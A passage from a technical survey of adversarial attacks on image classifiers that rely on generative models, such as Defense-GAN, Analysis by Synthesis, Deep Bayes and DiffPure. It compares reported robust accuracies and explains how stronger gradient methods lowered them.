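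The theorem suggests using at least as many Gaussians as there are classes. Jang and colleagues tested this on three toy datasets in which each class is a curve in the plane. Their "class-ignorant" models had one fewer Gaussian than there were classes. The "class-aware" models had one Gaussian per class and used the labels in training, so that each Gaussian learned to produce one curve.

They took 100 points on each curve, moved each 0.2 at right angles to the curve in both directions, and ran Invert and Classify on the moved points. The table gives the average distance between the result and the original point.

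| Dataset | Class-ignorant | Class-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Two moons | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

Class-aware training cut the error by 71% to 77%. Leaving the moved points alone would have given an error of exactly 0.2, so by this measure the class-ignorant defence was three to eight times worse than no defence, and the class-aware one was still worse than no defence on the spirals.

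Jang and colleagues identify two causes of failure. The search can start on the wrong curve and get stuck there, or it can stop on a bridge between two curves. Their class-aware defence removes the bridges and also starts a search on every curve, which addresses the first cause. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing bridges. They displaced the test points by a fixed rule, so the experiment measures how accurately the defence projects an input, not how well it resists an attacker.

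A mixture of Gaussians makes outputs on a bridge rare but still possible, because its density is never zero. An attacker can still use those outputs if the defence's search considers only the reconstruction error. Khayatkhoei and colleagues go further by training several separate generators and learning from the data how many to use, so that no code has to produce an image between two pieces. Tanielian and colleagues keep a single generator but discard codes where a small change causes a large change in the output, since bridges tend to come from those codes. Both methods were designed to improve generated images, and their experiments did not include an attacker. Another group of methods gives the prior separate or nearly separate pieces, according to the survey *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024).

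### Holes in probable places

Chen and colleagues tried two ways of avoiding the holes they had found in Defense-GAN's latent space, and neither worked. A defender could avoid the holes if they were improbable under the prior.

The penalty they added to Defense-GAN's search compares the numbers in the code with random draws from a standard normal distribution, using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how different two sets of samples are. For Analysis by Synthesis, which has one VAE per class, they penalised any code whose density was below the 90th percentile for codes of training images. This did not significantly improve robustness.

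The one-dimensional example suggests why requiring probable codes can fail. With k = 50, the generator produces the bad output 0.89 from the code z ≈ 0.028, which is very close to the peak of the prior. A density test would accept this code before most codes that produce natural inputs. The discrepancy penalty also ignores the order of the numbers in a code, so shuffling them leaves the penalty unchanged but may produce a completely different image.

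A density test should work better with a class-aware prior. Suppose the prior in the example consists of two Gaussians centred on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The code 0.028 is then almost five standard deviations from the nearer centre, so a density test would reject it. Without the test, the bad output would still be available even under this prior, and the test would accept the code if the prior were not class-aware.

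Holes can also arise without gaps between classes. Analysis by Synthesis gives each class its own generator, so no generator has to connect two classes. Yet Chen and colleagues found that a VAE trained on one digit could still reconstruct another digit well when its code had 32 numbers, though not when it had 8. They suggest matching the length of the code to the number of dimensions in which the data actually vary, or making the codes sparse, but they left testing to future work.

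### A wrong label or a different digit?

Morlock and Wang question whether latent-space attacks always produce adversarial examples. They started with Defense-VAE, a VAE trained to turn attacked images into clean ones, and added training losses that reward correctly classifiable outputs or group the codes by class. On MNIST, these changes raised accuracy against PGD examples aimed at the classifier from 97% to 98–99%. Grouping the codes by class did not help under the overpowered attack, where the original Defense-VAE had 44% accuracy and the modified versions had 39–43%.

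Morlock and Wang suspect that the attack is part of the cause. A latent-space attack can turn one digit into a convincing image of another while staying within the ℓ2 limit, and the classifier's output should then change. They show an example in which the change has an ℓ2 norm of 3.82. Training a classifier on such images with their original labels would teach it the wrong labels.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, give a definition that makes this objection precise. A changed image is an adversarial example only if its original label is still the most probable one under the true data distribution. When a classifier changes its answer on a generated image, there are three possibilities:

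- **The image is a natural example of the original class.** The classifier has made an ordinary error on the true data manifold.
- **The image doesn't look like natural data.** The generator has learned a manifold that is too wide, and the classifier has had no training on such images.
- **The image is a natural example of another class.** The new label is correct, and the attack has broken the rule that the true label must stay the same.

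Telling these apart normally requires knowing the true manifold, so Stutz and colleagues built a dataset whose manifold they knew. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and applied random shifts, rotations, shears and changes of size. An attacker could then alter the transformation and always get a genuine letter. These attacks succeeded, and they did so more often against classifiers that made more errors on clean test images. Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness on the true manifold is essentially the same as generalisation, the ability to label new natural images correctly.

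The learned manifold was less reliable. When Stutz and colleagues trained one generator on all classes together, small changes to the code sometimes produced a different character, even though they had limited the change in each number of the code to 0.1 to prevent this. A classifier trained on the resulting examples was slightly less accurate on clean test images than one trained normally. Training a separate generator for each class avoided most of the problem.

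This supports Morlock and Wang's objection. The objection also applies to the 3% result for Defense-GAN, because that defence uses one generator for all ten digits and the limit of 4.0 is larger than the change in Morlock and Wang's example. But neither they nor Jalal and colleagues count how often the digit really changes, so people would have to label the attacked images to find out how many of the successes are genuine. The objection wouldn't restore the original claims for Defense-GAN, since BPDA had already caused errors on 45% of images by changing pixels directly, and Chen and colleagues found many reconstructions that belonged to no class.

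### Training the classifier on latent attacks

A defender can also accept that the generator has bad outputs and teach the classifier to handle them. The Robust Manifold Defense, which Jalal and colleagues propose alongside their attack, trains the classifier to give similar answers to the two images in each overpowered pair. The overall objective is

minimise over θ: μ · (largest loss on any allowed pair) + (1 − μ) · (average loss on natural images)

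where θ stands for the classifier's weights and μ sets the balance. In practice, they started from an MNIST classifier that had already undergone adversarial training with PGD. They found 50 pairs, took one gradient step to bring the classifier's answers closer together, and ran five more rounds of ordinary adversarial training. They repeated this about ten times. Using too many pairs could make the classifier learn quirks of the generator and end up guessing at random.

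The table gives accuracy on MNIST test images under 40-step white-box PGD. TRADES is another form of adversarial training.

| ℓ2 budget | PGD training | TRADES | Robust Manifold Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.9% | 91.9% | 96.3% |
| 2.5 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 95.2% |

All three classifiers were trained against changes of up to 1.5. At 2.5, the two standard methods lose 14 and 22 percentage points, while the Robust Manifold Defense loses only one. That could be real robustness, or PGD could have stopped finding useful gradients. Running PGD for 100 steps changed the results very little, but that doesn't rule out the second explanation. A gradient-free attack would be a better check, but the published comparison contains only PGD. It also omits the overpowered attack on the finished MNIST classifier. For the CelebA gender classifier, Jalal and colleagues repeated that attack after training,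 and the share of pairs with different labels fell from 57% to 22%.

*Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tests latent training on more realistic pictures. The researchers trained StyleGAN, a GAN that generates detailed images, on ten broad classes from ImageNet. They replaced every photograph with the closest image the generator could make, so all the training and test images lay exactly in the generator's range. This removed the usual uncertainty about how well the generator fits the data. They compared classifiers under 50-step PGD on the pixels and a 50-step attack on the latent code.

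| Adversarial training | No attack | Pixel attack, ℓ∞ ≤ 4/255 | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| On pixel attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| On latent attacks | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| On both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

The ordinary classifier's 0.3% accuracy under the latent attack is the clearest evidence that a perfect projector is not enough as a defence. The generator produced every attacked image, so a perfect projector would have left them all unchanged. The attack could change each number in the latent code by at most 0.02, but it had no separate limit on changes to the pixels. Some pixel changes may therefore have been larger than a pixel budget would allow, and some may have altered the image's true class.

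Adversarial training on either pixel or latent attacks gave little protection against the other. A defender who adds a projector needs the classifier to withstand latent attacks, but training on pixel attacks alone left it with 7.2% accuracy under them. Training on both kept almost all the robustness to pixel attacks but raised accuracy under the latent attack to only 20.5%.

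## Are classifiers built from generative models harder to defeat?

Some defences replace the ordinary classifier with generative models, one trained for each class, and choose the class whose model best fits the input.

### Classifying by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule turns such models into a classifier:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x)

The likelihood p(x|y) is the probability that the model of class y assigns to image x. If all classes are equally common, the most probable class is the one with the highest likelihood.

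The attacker has no separate network to fool, but can still change the image until log p(x′|c) exceeds log p(x′|y) for some wrong class c. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the positive class's generator outputs points (z, 0) with z > 0, the negative class's generator outputs those with z < 0, and likelihood falls with squared distance from the generator's closest output. Changing x2 adds the same amount to both squared distances, so an attacker at (1, 0) has to change x1 by 1 to reach the decision boundary. But if the negative class's generator can also produce points up to z = 0.8, well beyond its training data, a change of 0.2 is enough to make the wrong class fit as well as the right one.

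### Analysis by Synthesis

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained one VAE per digit. Their classifier, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), uses the encoders only in training, because small changes can fool them. At test time it searches each VAE's latent space for the best code, and gives class y the score

ℓ_y(x) = max over z of ( −‖G_y(z) − x‖₂² / 2σ² − ½‖z‖₂² ) + constant.

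The second term penalises codes that are improbable under the prior. The search tries 8,000 random codes per VAE and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps.

This structure gives a simple safety margin. Ignore the penalty on z, and let r be the distance from the image to the true class's reconstruction and d the distance to the closest output of any other class. A change of length ε can increase r by at most ε and reduce d by at most ε, so the label cannot change while

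ε < (d − r) / 2.

The full version, with the penalty, gives an average margin of 0.69 on MNIST. This margin is estimated rather than proven, because it assumes the search found each wrong class's closest output.

Schott and colleagues also designed a latent descent attack against ABS:

1. Use the encoders to find the wrong class that best accounts for the current image.
2. Move the image 1% of the way towards that class's reconstruction.
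3. Repeat until the label changes, then search back towards the original for a smaller change that still works.

They combined it with many general-purpose attacks and kept the best result for each image. Binary ABS is a variant that first rounds every pixel to black or white.

| Model | Median ℓ2 change needed | Accuracy, ℓ2 ≤ 1.5 | Accuracy, ℓ∞ ≤ 0.3 | Accuracy, up to 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
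| Ordinary network | 1.1 | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Network trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 1.4 | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 2.3 | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 1.3 | 39% | 77% | 82% |

ABS does best against ℓ2 changes, the kind its squared-error score measures, and fails almost completely against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. Binary ABS does much better against those ℓ∞ changes, but most of the improvement comes from rounding the inputs, since an ordinary network with rounded inputs scored 64%. Many of the successful attacks on ABS produced images that look partway between two digits, which suggests that the attacker had few easier options.

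The purpose-built attack was not the strongest one. Latent descent needed a median change of 2.7 against ABS, while DeepFool, a general attack, needed 2.4 using gradients estimated by trial. The formula for the score suggests why. At the best code, a small shift in z leaves the score unchanged to first order, so an attacker can hold the codes fixed when computing the gradient:

∇ₓ(ℓ_c − ℓ_y) = ( G_c(z_c) − G_y(z_y) ) / σ²

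The most efficient direction is therefore from the true class's reconstruction to the wrong class's. Latent descent instead moves from the image to the wrong class's reconstruction, so it uses part of its perturbation budget to reproduce the VAE's blur.

### A longer code makes ABS weaker

Chen and colleagues tested their inversion attack on ABS. The attack replays the end of the search to estimate how the code changes with the image. Their BPDA baseline was a version of latent descent. The table gives the average ℓ2 change each attack needed on MNIST.

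| Length of latent code | Inversion attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.85 | 6.16 |
| 16 | 4.14 | 5.65 |
| 32 | 3.90 | 5.34 |

BPDA overstated the change needed to fool a classifier by 27% to 37%. On the 0-to-1 pixel scale, the inversion attack's figures become about 2.4, 2.1 and 2.0. These look close to the median of 2.3 that Schott and colleagues found, but this experiment also used only 3s and 5s, which may overstate the change needed with all ten digits.

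Lengthening the code from 8 to 32 numbers reduced the change needed to fool ABS by 20%. The same increase made a difference of only 3% for Defense-GAN. The effect on ABS is larger because a longer code also helps the wrong classes' VAEs reconstruct the image, so d shrinks faster than r in the safety margin. A purifier benefits from a generator that can reproduce more images, but ABS needs each generator to be bad at reproducing the other classes.

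Chen and colleagues still rate ABS as comparable to adversarial training, so their attack weakened the original claim without refuting it. The larger obstacle is scaling ABS to more complex images, since it had only 54% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images in a preliminary test by Schott and colleagues.

### One VAE with two thresholds

Ghosh, Losalka and Black (2018), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks Using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, use a single VAE whose prior has one Gaussian per class. The encoder maps an image to a code, and the model predicts the class whose Gaussian centre is closest to that code. It rejects the image if the code is too far from that centre or if the reconstruction is too far from the image.

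Meeting one threshold makes it harder for an attacker to meet the other. If a small change to an image of a 3 moves its code in among those of the 8s, the generator draws an 8, and the large reconstruction error exposes the attack. To pass both tests, the attacker needs a code near the centre for 8s that decodes to something like a 3. Ghosh and colleagues argue that such codes are very rare, and claim that the method is secure against white-box attacks.

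They tested this by choosing a wrong class and minimising, over the change δ,

(reconstruction error / τ_dec)ᵃ + (distance to the wrong class's centre / τ_enc)ᵇ + ‖δ‖²,

where τ_dec and τ_enc are the two thresholds and the exponents a and b, both above 1, make the loss rise steeply beyond them. They attacked 100 images from each class of MNIST and SVHN, aiming for each of the nine wrong classes in turn. The model rejected or correctly labelled every resulting image.

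This is the right kind of attack, but the perfect score is hard to interpret. On SVHN the model accepts and mislabels 4.6% of clean images, so a random sample of 1,000 should contain about 46 errors before any attack. Either Ghosh and colleagues left such images out, or their attack produced fewer errors than the unmodified images would have. The attack's objective also keeps rewarding a lower reconstruction error after the image has passed the threshold, unlike the objective used against MagNet.

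Later papers criticised this defence but did not settle whether it is robust. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) object that its evidence comes only from a weak single-step attack on simple datasets, but this objection overlooks the white-box test. Chen and colleagues say their inversion attack can be applied to the defence, but they tested it only on Defense-GAN and ABS. An attacker may not need the inversion attack, because the defence's encoder and decoder are ordinary differentiable networks.

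### How Deep Bayes failed

A more thorough attack exists for Deep Bayes, a family of VAE-based classifiers by Yingzhen Li, John Bradshaw and Yash Sharma. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose the version that its designers had found most robust. For each class, it draws ten random codes and scores each one on four things:

- how well a first decoder rebuilds the image;
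- how well a second decoder recovers the class label from the code;
- how probable the code is under the prior;
- how probable the code is under the encoder's own distribution.

On CIFAR-10, the model takes features from an ordinary pre-trained network instead of pixels. A detector also rejects images whose class probabilities look unusual for the predicted class.

Tramèr and colleagues first tried random noise. After a few thousand attempts per image, accuracy on MNIST fell below 50%. The drop came from the model's own randomness, not the added noise. Its random codes varied so much that it mislabelled even an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the model mislabelled it.

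They then compared the four parts of the score and found that only the label term differed much between classes. Running PGD on that term alone, with 100 random codes per step to average out the noise, cut accuracy below 5% on both MNIST (ℓ∞ ≤ 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255). The detector caught only 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, the attack evaded the detector every time by matching the pre-trained network's features to those of a real image from another class. On MNIST, each adversarial example worked on about 90% of attempts, and the success rate rose to 100% with the random codes fixed.

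These attacks defeat Deep Bayes, but they exploit its least generative parts. The second decoder predicts a label from a latent code much as an ordinary classifier would, and the CIFAR-10 attack fooled an ordinary feature extractor. ABS has neither component, and Tramèr and colleagues leave it as an exercise for readers to find out whether their attacks work against it.

### Why a good likelihood can give a bad label

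Fetaya and colleagues raise a problem that applies even to a pure Bayes-rule classifier. Training by maximum likelihood rewards a model for describing the whole image, and the label is a tiny part of that description. Their CIFAR-10 model needs about 3.5 bits per pixel value, or roughly 10,800 bits per image. Knowing which of ten classes the image belongs to can save at most

log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits.

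A model can therefore make almost no use of the class and still achieve an excellent likelihood. A gap of about 20 bits between classes is enough for 99.999% confidence in a label, but likelihood normally varies far more than that between images, so a likelihood threshold will not detect that an image has been paired with the wrong class.

They also prove that a nearly perfect model can be easy to attack. Their construction uses the fact that almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. Take 100 dimensions and two equally common classes:

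- **Class A** has 99% of its points in a thin shell between radius 1 and 1.1, and 1% inside the unit ball.
- **Class B** has 0.1% of its points inside the unit ball and the rest far away, between radius 2 and 3.

A point inside the unit ball is ten times as likely to belong to A as to B. Suppose the model describes B perfectly but treats A as uniform over the whole ball of radius 1.1. This error is small, with a KL divergence of about 0.04. But the unit ball contains only 1/1.1¹⁰⁰, or 0.007%, of the larger ball's volume, so under the model, a point there is about 14 times as likely to belong to B as to A. An attacker can move almost any point from A inwards by at most 0.1 and get the label B. The new point is also about 15 times as probable under the model as the old one, so a likelihood threshold would accept it.

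The proof shows that a good fit cannot guarantee robustness in general, but it does not show that natural images have this geometry. Fetaya and colleagues therefore also tested Glow, a generative model that computes exact likelihoods. They set a likelihood threshold for rejecting images and used the boundary attack, which needs no gradients. It starts from an image of the wrong class and moves towards the original while keeping the wrong label. On CIFAR-10, with ℓ2 changes of up to 33/255 (about 0.13), the attack fooled the classifier and evaded the detector every time.

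They traced this to how the model scored images between classes. When they blended pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes, the model rated the blends as slightly more likely than real images, and all the blends passed a threshold that rejected 21% of real test images. On MNIST, the likelihood dropped between classes as it should, and the attack that took the detector into account failed completely. But a simpler attack that ignored the detector still fooled both the detector and the classifier on 36% to 43% of MNIST images at ℓ2 ≤ 1.5.

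To find out what made CIFAR-10 harder, they pasted MNIST digits onto CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but it again gave high likelihoods to blended images. The difficulty therefore comes from the detail that makes images realistic but is unrelated to their class.

### Diffusion models as classifiers

Diffusion models describe that detail much better. Training adds Gaussian noise ε to an image and teaches a network ε̂ to predict the noise, here with a class label as an extra input. A lower prediction error means a higher lower bound on the likelihood. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, a different group from the one behind the inversion attack, classify with the score

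score(y) = −E[ w_t · ‖ε̂(x_t, t, y) − ε‖₂² ],

where x_t is the image with noise at level t and w_t is a weight. The class whose label gives the smallest error wins.

An ideal diffusion model would have 100% robust accuracy, according to one calculation. However, the calculation assumes a model that fits both the training and test sets perfectly. Such a model has in effect memorised each test image with its label, so an attacked image remains closest to its own original. The result therefore provides little evidence about robustness on new images.

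Their real model did much worse on its own, so they added a step called likelihood maximisation. It takes five gradient steps to lower the prediction error without using a class label, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. This is a form of purification, with the same aim as PixelDefend's search. They call the combination the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC). The table gives accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images, mostly under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks.

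| Method | No attack | ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255 | ℓ2 ≤ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, an earlier generative classifier | 92.9% | 8.2% | 26.4% |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% |
| Likelihood maximisation, then an ordinary classifier | 87.9% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| RDC | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ attacks | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% |

Two earlier generative classifiers scored 0% under both attacks. The diffusion classifier clearly improves on them, but most of RDC's ℓ∞ robustness depends on the purification step. With that step, switching from an ordinary classifier to the diffusion classifier adds only four percentage points.

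The 75.7% figure is therefore only as reliable as the attack on the purifier, which used BPDA with the identity approximation because exact gradients through five steps need too much memory. With a single purification step, the attack left 69.5% accuracy using exact gradients and 69.9% using BPDA. This supports BPDA for one step, but errors in the approximation could build up over five. Chen, Dong and colleagues also report that using one random noise level per step greatly improved robustness, and they credit the added randomness. But they found that RDC's gradients barely vary from run to run, which makes it less likely that noisy gradients explain the result.

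In a related design, *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains a small classifier on the internal features of a frozen diffusion model, which processes a noisy copy of the image. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) re-tested one such classifier and reports that averaging gradients over the noise could cut its accuracy from 46.0% to 17.3%. The result does not refute RDC, because this design uses a conventional classifier on top of the features instead of Bayes' rule, but it shows that AutoAttack alone can badly overestimate the robustness of a randomised defence.

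### What the certificates guarantee

A certificate proves that no change within a given radius can alter the label, which avoids the dispute over attacks. The follow-up paper *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) bounds how fast the diffusion classifier's output can change. The bound cannot certify an ℓ2 radius above 0.39, and the average certified radius was only 0.156.

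They got larger radii from randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes a vote. If the winning class gets at least a share p_A of the votes and every other class at most p_B, the label cannot change within

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ),

where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is about 0.64. The method needs a classifier that works on noisy images, so they derived a version of the diffusion classifier that scores these directly.

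| Certified ℓ2 radius, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed diffusion classifier | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% |
| Previous best: diffusion denoising, then an ordinary classifier | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% |

These figures hold against any attacker, apart from a small statistical error in estimating the votes. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 70.7%, close to the 77.0% that the plain diffusion classifier kept under attack, so a similar level of robustness to ℓ2 changes is plausible. On ImageNet images shrunk to 64×64 pixels, certified accuracy at the same radius was 38.3%.

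Certification takes 100 million to a billion network evaluations per CIFAR-10 image, and it covers the smoothed classifier, not RDC. The ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 also allows changes far larger than the certified ℓ2 radii, so RDC's 75.7% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks remains an experimental result.

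## Does a diffusion purifier hold when its gradients are computed correctly?

DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, purifies a CIFAR-10 image in 100 steps, compared with RDC's five. Nie, Guo and colleagues reported in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) that DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy at ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255, better than the adversarial training methods they compared it with. Other researchers have since reduced that accuracy to below 50%, mostly by attacking the same defence with better gradients.

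### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model describes a gradual change from a natural image at time 0 to pure noise at time 1. DiffPure goes only part of the way, to a time t*, and then back. The outward journey takes a single calculation:

x(t*) = √α(t*) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε, with α(t) = exp( −∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds )

Here xₐ is the attacked image, ε is fresh Gaussian noise and β(t) is the rate at which the model adds noise. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, t* is 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, α(0.1) is about 0.90, so the image keeps 95% of its contrast and each pixel value gains noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, where a budget of 8/255 allows a change of 0.063. The noise's standard deviation is therefore about five times the largest change the attacker can make to any one value.

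The return journey removes the noise in small steps of length h:

x̂(t − h) = x̂(t) + ½·β(t)·h·[ x̂(t) + 2·s(x̂(t), t) ] + √(β(t)·h) · ξ

where ξ is more Gaussian noise and s is the score model, a neural network trained to estimate the gradient of log pₜ(x). This is the direction in which an image becomes more probable among natural images with that much noise. The score model is all that DiffPure knows about natural images, so it plays the part of the prior. With h = 0.001, the return takes 100 steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

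In the two-dimensional example, where natural inputs lie on the horizontal axis, a perfect score model would have the vertical component −x2/(1 − α(t)). This pulls x2 towards zero, and the pull grows as the noise shrinks. By the end, x2 is zero whatever the attacker did to it, as with exact projection. But purification also adds some random movement along the axis, which can push an input near the class boundary to the wrong side.

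### How much of the attack the noise removes

Nie and colleagues prove that as noise is added, the distribution of attacked images gets steadily closer to that of clean images, measured by KL divergence. The theorem does not say how close they are at t* = 0.1. For a single image this is easy to work out, because the noisy clean image and the noisy attacked image follow two Gaussians with the same spread:

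KL = α·‖δ‖² / ( 2·(1 − α) )

If the attack changes every value by the full 8/255, then ‖δ‖ is about 3.5 on the −1 to 1 scale and the divergence is about 52, where 0 would mean that the two distributions were indistinguishable. The noise is large in total but spreads over 3,072 directions, so its standard deviation in the direction of the attack is only 0.32, about a tenth of the distance the attack has moved the image. The two distributions may be closer than this over a whole dataset, but noise alone does not hide an attack of this size, so the score model has to remove it.

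A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified and clean images by ‖δ‖ plus two terms that grow with t*. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a purifier trained on attacked images, points out that this bound is always larger than ‖δ‖, so it cannot show that purification brings an image closer to the original. For CIFAR-10, the noise term alone is at least 27, compared with 3.5 for the attack.

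The bound reflects a real trade-off, since too much noise destroys the image's content. In tests by Li, Sun and colleagues on a faster version of DiffPure, raising t* from 0.1 to 0.15 increased robust accuracy from 42% to 49% but lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 88%.

### Gradients through a hundred steps

To differentiate through a network, software normally stores every intermediate value from the forward run. DiffPure runs a large network 100 times in sequence, which multiplies the memory needed by 100. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 GB. Attackers have got around this limit in three ways.

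Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which stores almost nothing. It treats denoising as a continuous process and runs it backwards from the purified image, reconstructing the intermediate images and updating the gradient as it goes. This would be exact with infinitely small steps, but with finite steps the reconstruction drifts. If one denoising step computes x′ = x + h·f(x), the reverse step computes x′ − h·f(x′), which misses x by h·(f(x′) − f(x)). The method then evaluates the gradient at slightly wrong images, and the errors can build up.

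Lee and Kim's surrogate process removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, for example 20 instead of 100, so ordinary differentiation fits in memory. This gives the exact gradient of a slightly different purifier. The attacker uses the surrogate only to construct the adversarial image, then tests it on the real DiffPure.

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient of the real purifier and costs time instead of memory:

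1. Run the purifier once, saving only the image after each step.
2. Take the last step, rerun it from its saved input, and this time keep the values inside the network.
3. Carry the gradient back through that one step, then discard those values.
4. Do the same for the step before, and so on back to the input.

A hundred saved CIFAR-10 images take up only about a megabyte. Kang, Song and Li (2023) found in *DiffAttack* that memory use stayed almost constant for processes of up to 1,000 steps.

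Lee and Kim give the clearest comparison of these methods. They tested a version of DiffPure with deterministic denoising and only ten steps, which is short enough for ordinary differentiation. Under the same attack, its accuracy was 70% with adjoint gradients and 36% with exact ones. Gradients from a four-step surrogate also gave 36%. Since only the gradients differed, about half of the apparent robustness was an artefact of the adjoint method.

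They found the same problem in SODEF, a defence that does not use diffusion. SODEF kept 58% accuracy when attacked using adjoint gradients, apparently an improvement on the undefended classifier's 54%. Its accuracy was only 49% when the attack used exact gradients, so adding the defence had made the classifier easier to attack.

For the real DiffPure, the surrogate's accuracy depended on its step size. Robust accuracy was 74% when the attack used the adjoint method, 63% with a four-step surrogate, 50% with ten steps and 47% with 20.

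Attacks that avoid the purifier's gradients would not have exposed the problem. In Kang and colleagues' tests, DiffPure kept 83% accuracy against SPSA, the trial-based attack that had defeated PixelDefend, and 78% against BPDA with the identity approximation. Each SPSA trial runs the purifier with fresh noise, which probably hides the small differences that the attack relies on.

### From 71% to about 46%

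DiffAttack adds a second term to the usual classification loss. Let xₜ be the noisy image at time t on the way out and x′ₜ the image at the same time on the way back. The attack maximises

L_class + λ · E[ w(t) · d(xₜ, x′ₜ) ]

where d is a distance, w(t) and λ are weights, and the average runs over random times and noise. Pushing the two images apart spoils the reconstruction. It also supplies gradients from the middle of the process, which have fewer steps to travel back through. DiffAttack keeps working on an image after the classifier first gets it wrong, because with a random purifier one error may be luck.

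*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) is the most detailed check of all these attacks, and it also quotes a result from Yiming Liu and colleagues. The table gives the figures for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255. The classifiers are WideResNets (WRN) with 28 and 70 layers. "Draws" are the purifications averaged for each gradient.

| Evaluation | Classifier | Gradients | Attack | Robust accuracy |
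|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | Adjoint | AutoAttack | 70.64% |
| Nie and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | Adjoint | AutoAttack | 71.29% |
| Kang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | Disputed | DiffAttack | 46.88% |
| Kang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | Disputed | DiffAttack | 45.31% |
| Lee and Kim | WRN-28-10 | Surrogate | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim | WRN-70-16 | Surrogate | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | 51.13% |
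| Li, Sun and colleagues | Apparently WRN-70-16 | Checkpointing | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | 45.83% |
| Liu and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | Checkpointing | AutoAttack | 62.11% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | Corrected checkpointing | AutoAttack, 10 steps, 128 draws | 48.05% |

How DiffAttack computed its gradients is disputed. Kang and colleagues present checkpointing as part of their attack, but Kassis and colleagues report that the attack on DiffPure still used the adjoint method. If Kassis and colleagues are right, the extra loss and the persistence must have produced the improvement. Against a purifier with discrete steps, to which the adjoint method does not apply, accuracy was 55% under DiffAttack, compared with 75% under BPDA.

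The choice of attack matters as much as the gradients. With the same surrogate gradients, Lee and Kim's version of AutoAttack left the smaller classifier with 64%, compared with 47% under PGD. Chen, Dong and colleagues had also used checkpointing against DiffPure and measured 53.52%, which Li, Sun and colleagues put down to too few attack steps or noise draws. Their own attack seems to have used enough, since doubling the draws gave 45.64% and doubling the steps gave 46.16%. It is expensive, though. Each image requires

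100 denoising steps × 20 draws × 200 attack steps = 400,000

runs of the diffusion network, before counting the gradients.

A robust accuracy of about 46% is far above the 0% of an undefended classifier, but it means the purifier no longer outperforms adversarial training. In Lee and Kim's tests, the best of the smaller adversarially trained classifiers kept 65% to 66% accuracy under PGD. Putting a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier cut its accuracy from 69% to 58%. Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination helped, but they had measured it with adjoint gradients.

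The length of the denoising process gives little protection of its own. Li, Sun and colleagues replaced DiffPure's random denoising with a deterministic method that works with any number of steps. They found that using 100 steps made the attack harder to compute but did not make adversarial examples rarer. Robust accuracy was 41.2% with 100 steps and 41.4% with one, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 91.8% when the steps were cut to one.

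### Errors in supposedly exact gradients

Checkpointing is exact only if rerunning a step reproduces the original step. Kassis and colleagues examined existing attacks and found several ways in which this, or some other part of the calculation, can go wrong:

- A widely used software library rounds the time t differently from the code that reruns the step, so the score model receives a slightly different time. The discrepancy accumulates over the process.
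- Some purifiers use random numbers in ways that affect the gradient, and the rerun has to use the same numbers.
- The code for DiffHammer, another attack on diffusion purifiers, saved images from small denoising steps but computed gradients as if they came from larger ones.
- Attacks on guided purifiers, which keep referring back to the input during denoising, left out the gradients that pass through this guidance.
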